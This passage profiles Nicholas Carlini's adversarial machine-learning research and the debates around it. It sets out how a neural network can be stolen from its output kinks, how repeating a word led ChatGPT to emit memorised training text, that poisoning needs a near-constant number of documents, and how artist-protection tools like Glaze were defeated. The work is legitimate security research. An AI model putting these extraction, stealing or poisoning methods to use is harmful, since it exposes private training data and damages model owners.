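Expert reviewers were also scarce. Each of the three main machine-learning conferences was receiving between fifty and a hundred defense papers at a time. To see how this lets bad papers through, suppose that a conference gets 80 papers with faulty tests, assigns three reviewers to each, and can count on half of its reviewers to notice the fault. The chance that all three miss it is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in eight, so about ten of the papers get past review by luck alone. (The 80 and the half are made up for illustration.)

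Finally, authors gain nothing by breaking their own work. Someone who spends six months on a defense and then defeats it has a negative result, which conferences rarely accept. Carlini did not think anyone set out to test badly, but good tests take time, and authors have little reason to spend it if reviewers don't insist.

As a partial remedy, Carlini suggested that conferences accept more modest claims. Reviewers seemed to want defenses that worked under every threat model with high accuracy, but papers that claimed this were nearly always wrong. Good papers with narrower claims were getting rejected.

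The shortage of experts explains the failures of 2020 better than it explains Sabre. Skilled people needed two months to break the thirteen defenses, but it takes no expertise to see that 94% is more than 83%, and the warning about the gray image had been in print since 2019. In the 2024 post, Carlini wrote that he had "no idea" why this was still happening, though his best guess was that people don't realize how hard the problem is. A reviewer who knows nothing about complexity theory would still be suspicious of a paper that claimed to settle whether P equals NP, the field's most famous question, and would ask for an expert. Reviewers of defenses against adversarial examples didn't seem to do the same.

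### The collaborators

Carlini has done much of this work with the same few people. Athalye worked mainly on the tests of image defenses, and Tramèr on how to design such tests. Carlini also worked with Tramèr, Jagielski and Nasr on a different kind of attack, which extracts information about what a model has learned or how its makers built it.

Matthew Jagielski, Carlini and Ilya Mironov presented a method for stealing a neural network at CRYPTO, a cryptography conference, in 2020. The attacker sends inputs to a remote model and sees only the outputs. The method works on networks whose neurons output zero until their weighted input becomes positive. If the attacker moves an input along a straight line, the output also follows a straight line, with a kink wherever a neuron switches on or off. The attacker can work out the weights from these kinks. Suppose one neuron computes max(0, 2a + 3b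 − 1) from inputs a and b, and the network multiplies the result by 5. When the neuron switches on, the output's slope jumps by 10 in the a direction and by 15 in the b direction. The attacker now knows the neuron weighs its two inputs in the ratio 2 to 3. After recovering one layer this way, the attacker can move on to the next. Carlini says the researchers could prove, for the models they extracted, that the copy matched the original to 30 bits of precision.

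Tramèr and Jagielski were also among the eleven people who worked with Carlini to extract training data from GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. Theorists had long known that a model could leak the data it learned from, but it was unclear whether large language models did so in practice. Using only queries to GPT-2, the researchers recovered hundreds of pieces of its training data, including personal information and web addresses from leaked emails. In 2023 Carlini, Nasr, Jagielski, Tramèr and others extracted more than a thousand training images from image generators.

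Milad Nasr led the extension of this work to ChatGPT, which millions of people were using. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues asked it to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and began to output other text, some of it memorized from its training data. With about $200 of queries, they extracted more than 10,000 verbatim passages. They told OpenAI and waited 90 days before publishing, which is standard practice for flaws in software that people rely on. Attacks on academic defenses rarely need such a delay because hardly anyone uses those defenses.

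Tramèr is now a professor at ETH Zürich, where Javier Rando and Edoardo Debenedetti were among the students who worked with Carlini. Both helped build *AutoAdvExBench*. Rando and Carlini also took part in a 2025 study of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants material in a model's training data. The study found that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models get larger.

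Many of these people worked together again on Nasr and colleagues' 2025 study of language-model defenses, which presented evidence that most of the defenses they tested did not work. Its fourteen authors included researchers at ETH Zürich and at three competing developers, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By April 2026 Nasr was publishing with Carlini at Anthropic.

### Open publication and the move to Anthropic

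Carlini left Google DeepMind in March 2025 over what its researchers could publish. He believes that research on security and flaws in machine learning should be open by default, because the field has a lot to learn in little time. He also thinks that scientific papers should be written for scientists, not promoted like press releases or hedged like legal briefs. He wrote that DeepMind's leadership did not share these beliefs, and that getting papers approved had become much harder since he joined. He had managed to publish only by forcing papers through, "regardless of what the rules say". He kept the details of his complaints private, so outsiders can't judge how much the rules obstructed him or why DeepMind had them.

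Carlini considered starting a security nonprofit and, briefly, becoming a professor. He chose Anthropic partly because he could influence large models before their release, and partly because the decision was easy to reverse. After more than twenty hours of conversations with Anthropic's staff, he concluded that the company shared his views on publishing security research. But he acknowledged that he had received some special assurances and didn't know whether anyone else would get them. In his post, he answered "Absolutely not" to the question of whether he trusted the company completely.

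Much of Carlini's published work at Anthropic has been about what Claude, the company's AI model, can do as a programmer and as an attacker. In February 2026 he described using a team of Claude agents to build a C compiler, a program that translates C code into instructions a computer can run. Two months later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a new model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Given flaws in the Firefox browser that an earlier model had found, the new model wrote working exploits 181 times, while the earlier one had managed two in several hundred attempts. In May, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), including Carlini and Nasr, followed this up with *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*.

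The work has also brought Carlini into contact with government. Willison noted a June 2026 report by the news site Axios that Carlini and two colleagues were meeting the US Commerce Department during a dispute over export controls on Anthropic's models. A jailbreak had prompted the government's action.

Full openness is harder to defend when researchers find flaws in widely used software. When the April post appeared, software maintainers had yet to fix more than 99% of the flaws that Carlini and colleagues had found, so the researchers withheld the details. Professional testers check the most serious reports before Anthropic sends them to maintainers, and the researchers promised to publish the details within 135 days of each report. Until then, they published cryptographic hashes of some of the withheld documents. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and changing even one character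 of the file gives a different string. Once the documents are public, anyone can recompute the hashes and confirm that the researchers had written the documents before making their claims.

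## Does the focus on attacks discourage work on defenses?

Some people were angry with Carlini for breaking defenses. In a podcast interview, *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)* (2025), he recalled them saying that he didn't care about humanity and wanted to make the designers look bad. He answered them in June 2024 with an essay, "Why I Attack". In the interview he conceded that half of the accusation was true, since he doesn't choose his work by asking what would do the most good. If he did, he would probably be a doctor. He attacks systems because he enjoys it and is better at it than at most other things. He tries to maximize the product of his skill at a kind of work and its importance, and he thinks that attacks generally move the field forward.

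Critics have given several reasons to doubt that last part. The sharpest dispute concerned a tool that many artists were already using.

### The dispute over Glaze

Glaze is a free program from Ben Zhao's group at the University of Chicago for artists who fear that someone will use an image generator to copy their style. Copying a style typically involves fine-tuning, which means training the generator a little further on some of the artist's pictures. Glaze changes each picture slightly before the artist publishes it. The picture looks much the same to a person, but a realistic charcoal portrait may look like an abstract painting to the generator, which then learns the wrong style.

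With Glaze, the usual roles are reversed, because the artist is trying to fool a model and the copier wants the model to keep working. Albert, Delano and colleagues (2021) complained in *Adversarial for Good?* that few researchers built such tools. They read the impact statements in NeurIPS 2020 papers on attacks and defenses and found that most researchers assumed robust systems are always desirable, attackers are bad and defenders are good. Someone who shares their complaint could see an attack on Glaze as siding with the copiers.

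In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists from Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando, Carlini and Tramèr (2024) tested Glaze and two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth. They chose five historical artists and five contemporary ones whose work probably appeared rarely in the image generator's training data. For each artist, they fine-tuned one copy of the generator on 18 protected pictures and another on unprotected art, then used both to produce images from the same ten prompts. Five online workers compared each pair of images, with separate comparisons for image quality and closeness to the artist's style.

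Each attack was tested on ten prompts with five votes each, and its success rate was the share of votes for the image that came from protected art. A rate of 50% means that the protection made no difference, and a rate near zero means that it worked very well. The best of the four attacks had a median above 40% against every tool, and it used only image-processing software that predated the protections. The tools still gave some protection, since 40% is less than 50%. When the researchers picked the best of the four results for each image, the copies from protected art did better than those from unprotected art, but the attacker had four tries at each image, while the unprotected art had only one.

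Glaze also did worse than its developers had reported when nobody was trying to defeat it. With a standard fine-tuning script that differed slightly from the Glaze team's, workers preferred the copy made from protected art to the copy made from unprotected art 30% of the time. The Glaze team's results implied at most 10%, because a viewer would have reason to prefer the copy from protected art only if copying had failed for the unprotected images (4% in their study) or succeeded for the protected ones (6%).

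The online workers were not artists. Most artists Hönig and colleagues approached were reluctant to join a study that showed the limits of these tools. The researchers argued that the opinions of ordinary viewers matter too, because those viewers are potential customers.

In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) objected, among other things, that an earlier attack on Glaze had little effect on artists who weren't well-known historical figures. The new attack worked about equally well for historical artists (42.2%) and contemporary ones (43.5%).

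The Glaze team thanked the researchers for testing Glaze rigorously and telling them before publication. They released version 2.1 to resist the new attack. They argued that the attack destroys details of the artist's style along with Glaze's changes, especially in faces and textured art. They later added that the researchers' code produced better images than the team's own version of the attack.

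Their main disagreement was about whether to release such tools at all. They took the paper to mean that nobody should release a protective tool that might fail later, and that "imperfect protection is worse than no protection at all". They pointed to antivirus scanners, firewalls and spam filters, which are useful even though they aren't guaranteed to work forever. Artists are losing work now, so a tool that helps for a while can still do a lot of good.

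Hönig and colleagues make a narrower claim in the revised version of their paper, which discusses Glaze 2.1. They warn that insecure tools "may mislead artists to believe it is safe to release their work". Such artists could end up worse off than if they had used no tool and been more cautious. This applies only to artists who publish pictures because of Glaze, since those who would have published anyway lose a little image quality and may stop some copiers. Hönig and colleagues also urge people to develop other kinds of protection for artists. But they say that tools of this type can never be reliable, and the Glaze team had good reason to read that as discouragement.

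Much therefore depends on what artists believe. The Glaze team says that most or all of them understand that this is an ongoing battle, while Hönig and colleagues worry that press coverage has made the tools look safer than they are. Neither side offers survey evidence. On its website, the Glaze team calls the tool "not a permanent solution" and lists both known attacks, but it also assures artists that a series of simple edits cannot break it. At least one of those edits significantly weakened the protection in Hönig and colleagues' tests.

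The comparison with antivirus software also has a weakness. An antivirus update protects the same computer, but a new version of Glaze can't change a picture that someone has already downloaded. An artist can protect the picture again and replace it online, but the older copy may survive in an internet archive. Anyone with the older copy can wait for a better attack, and the artist can't respond.

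### Does publishing an attack do harm?

Both artists and copiers can learn from an attack paper. Hönig and colleagues answer that even unskilled copiers could have beaten these tools from the start, because the necessary software was already available. This is a good reason to think that withholding the attack would not have protected artists from a determined copier, but it is less convincing for a lazy one, who now has a tested method to follow. In return, artists learn not to rely on these tools when deciding what to publish.

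The Glaze team keeps its source code private to make adaptive attacks harder. This goes against Kerckhoffs' principle, and it did not prevent the attack by Hönig and colleagues, who ran the released program without seeing the code.

In *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)*, Carlini discussed how much warning attackers should give a system's makers. People who find software flaws usually give 90 days' notice, and the deadline is firm because a company without one may never fix the bug. This works when a fix exists. When Carlini and others found a way to steal part of an OpenAI model, OpenAI could change its service to block the attack. But researchers had been looking for a fix for adversarial examples for ten years, and he thought another 90 days would not help. He compared this to finding a way to create a new pathogen, where advance notice would do little good. He leaned toward the software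 rules, partly because of his background, but admitted that he didn't know which comparison was right. Glaze could be only partly fixed, since its makers could improve the program but not the pictures already in circulation.

If Carlini had left Glaze alone, someone else would probably have broken it, since other groups attack these tools too. TU Darmstadt's *Light in the darkness* (2025) announced LightShed, a method by Hanna Foerster and colleagues that removes such protections. According to TU Darmstadt, LightShed detected pictures protected by a tool called Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy. Ahmad-Reza Sadeghi, one of LightShed's designers, called the work an opportunity to develop better protection together with artists.

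### Small pixel changes and real threats

Most of the image defenses that Carlini broke were meant to stop attackers who make tiny changes to a picture. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, doubted that such attackers exist. Four of the five authors worked at Google Brain, which Carlini joined that year. The five considered well over fifty papers on these defenses but found no compelling example of a real system whose attacker would need to make an undetectable change.

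Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Spammers write their messages from scratch, so they don't have to stay close to an original. A pirate who streams a boxing match can crop the picture to get past a copyright filter, and viewers won't mind.

An attacker can also submit ordinary pictures until the model gets one wrong. Many defenses make this easier, because they increase the number of mistakes on ordinary pictures. Whether such a defense is worth using then depends on how common attacks are. Suppose that an ordinary model gets 95% of normal pictures right and none under attack, while a defended one gets 90% and 45%. The defense costs 5 points on normal pictures and gains 45 on attacked ones, so it pays off only if more than 10% of the pictures come from an attacker. (These numbers are invented. For one real defense that Gilmer and colleagues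 discuss, the break-even point was 7.1%.)

Ian Goodfellow, one of the five, partly disagreed with his co-authors. He thought the number of errors mattered less for security than how easily attackers could find them and reuse them against other models. He also defended research on small changes as basic science that might help with security later.

Gilmer and colleagues criticized papers on defenses, but their criticism also applies to attacks on those defenses, because breaking a defense that no real system needs does not make anyone safer. They complained of "cycles of falsification" and noted that Carlini and his co-authors had by then shown that 18 defenses were weaker than reported. They also tested Mądry's defense for MNIST, which nobody had broken under its own rules. When they changed the background of each image as much as they liked but left the digit readable, the defense's accuracy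 fell to 0%.

Carlini accepted much of this in his 2022 look back at *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. He regretted not having said that real attackers can often make large changes or invent a new input. He had studied small changes because they are harder for the attacker, and someone who can fool a model with a tiny change can also do it when larger ones are allowed. This is a good argument for using small changes to prove that a model is weak, but not that it is strong, since a defense can withstand tiny changes and fail against large ones, as Mądry's did.

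In the 2019 guidelines, Carlini and colleagues gave a scientific reason for the same tests. They pointed out that small changes to an input can reduce a model to random guessing, even on tasks where it normally outperforms people. Robustness tests therefore measure something that ordinary accuracy misses, whether or not any criminal would use the attack.

By 2022 Carlini was asking the critics' question himself. One slide in *A crisis in adversarial machine learning* (Carlini, 2022) reads "Who even is the adversary here?", and in a later one he asks for more attacks and defenses on practical systems. The work on Glaze and ChatGPT fits that request, but the weeks he spent on Sabre in 2024 do not, because Sabre was another defense against small pixel changes.

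### Is there room for a modest defense?

Designers who expect someone to attack whatever they publish may decide that only a perfect defense is worth submitting. Carlini raised a similar concern in 2020 when he complained that narrower papers were being rejected, though he blamed reviewers. He wrote that "waiting for the one paper that solves it all isn't going to work", and he preferred small, well-tested advances. He did not say how many good papers conferences had rejected, so it is hard to know how common the problem was.

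Carlini held that designers may limit what the attacker knows and can do, if the limits are realistic, but may not choose which attack a tester uses. For example, a social network might ban a user after one forbidden upload, so a defense built for it could reasonably assume the attacker gets very few tries.

Gilmer and colleagues wanted more papers like one that built a spam filter to catch deliberately misspelled words. They praised the filter, which targeted a trick spammers were using at the time, even though other tricks could still get past it.

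Carlini has also helped to build a defense with a narrow claim. In Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, the defender adds random noise to an image, cleans it with a diffusion model (an image generator that works by removing noise) and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. The defender repeats this many times and takes the most common label. A small change to the image makes little difference among so much noise, and a theorem from earlier work says how little. If the winning label gets a share p of the votes, with p above one half, no change shorter than

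R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left. If σ is 0.5 and the label wins 84% of the votes, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 1, so R is about 0.5. In practice the defender has to estimate p from a limited number of votes, which leaves a small chance of error.

Carlini and colleagues could guarantee the right answer on 71% of ImageNet pictures for any change of up to 0.5 in Euclidean distance. That was 14 percentage points better than the previous best, and they did it without training any new models. Unlike the result of an attack, the 71% is a lower bound on robust accuracy, so no later attack can reduce it.

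The limit is very small, however. A change of 0.5, spread evenly over a typical ImageNet picture, shifts each color value by about a third of one brightness level. The guarantee doesn't cover larger changes, and the defender has to run both models many times for each picture.

### Is breaking easier, and better rewarded?

Carlini agrees that breaking defenses is easier than building them. In *Nicholas Carlini (Google DeepMind)*, he gave the standard reason from computer security, which is that a defender has to stop every attack while an attacker needs only one that works. If a programmer forgets a single check, ordinary users may never trigger the fault, but an attacker can trigger it every time. Defenders in machine learning are in a worse position because people keep discovering new kinds of attack.

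Carlini once recorded his screen while breaking a defense that tries to detect adversarial examples, and it took him about 142 minutes. Afterward, the detector rated an attacked image as more suspicious than a normal one less than 2% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. It must be discouraging to lose months of work in an afternoon. Carlini (2018) advised researchers to learn to break defenses before building them, because someone who can't break the best existing defense is unlikely to improve on it.

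The rewards for research on attacks are mixed. The 2018 paper on obfuscated gradients won a best-paper award, but Euro S&P had rejected *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and breaking a defense with a simple attack brings little prestige.

Research on defenses continued despite the attacks. Two years after the 2018 paper, each of the three main machine-learning conferences was still receiving between fifty and a hundred papers on defenses. That number can't show how many people would have worked on defenses without the attacks, or whether the more careful researchers had left. To find out, someone would have to compare researchers whose defenses Carlini and others broke with similar researchers whose defenses nobody attacked.

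The attacks also helped designers decide what to work on. The 2018 talk listed Mądry's adversarial training on CIFAR-10 as a challenge for others, because Athalye, Carlini and Wagner had not been able to break it at all. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (2019) described adversarial training as one of the few effective defenses but one that needed too much computation for most users, and presented a version that needed little more than ordinary training.

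Still, Carlini said in the 2025 interview that the robustness of image models had barely improved in four or five years. This could be because attacks drove good designers away, or because the problem is very hard, which is Carlini's explanation. A comparison in his 2022 slides supports him. Cipher designers also work among people who try to break everything they publish, and by Carlini's account they took less than six years to reach AES, which he calls "basically perfect". Constant attack evidently doesn't prevent good defenses, at least when the problem is as clearly defined as encryption.

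Carlini guesses that models will remain easy to fool for years, and that engineers will have to build systems that stay secure even when the model inside them fails. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which he co-wrote, applies this idea to language models.
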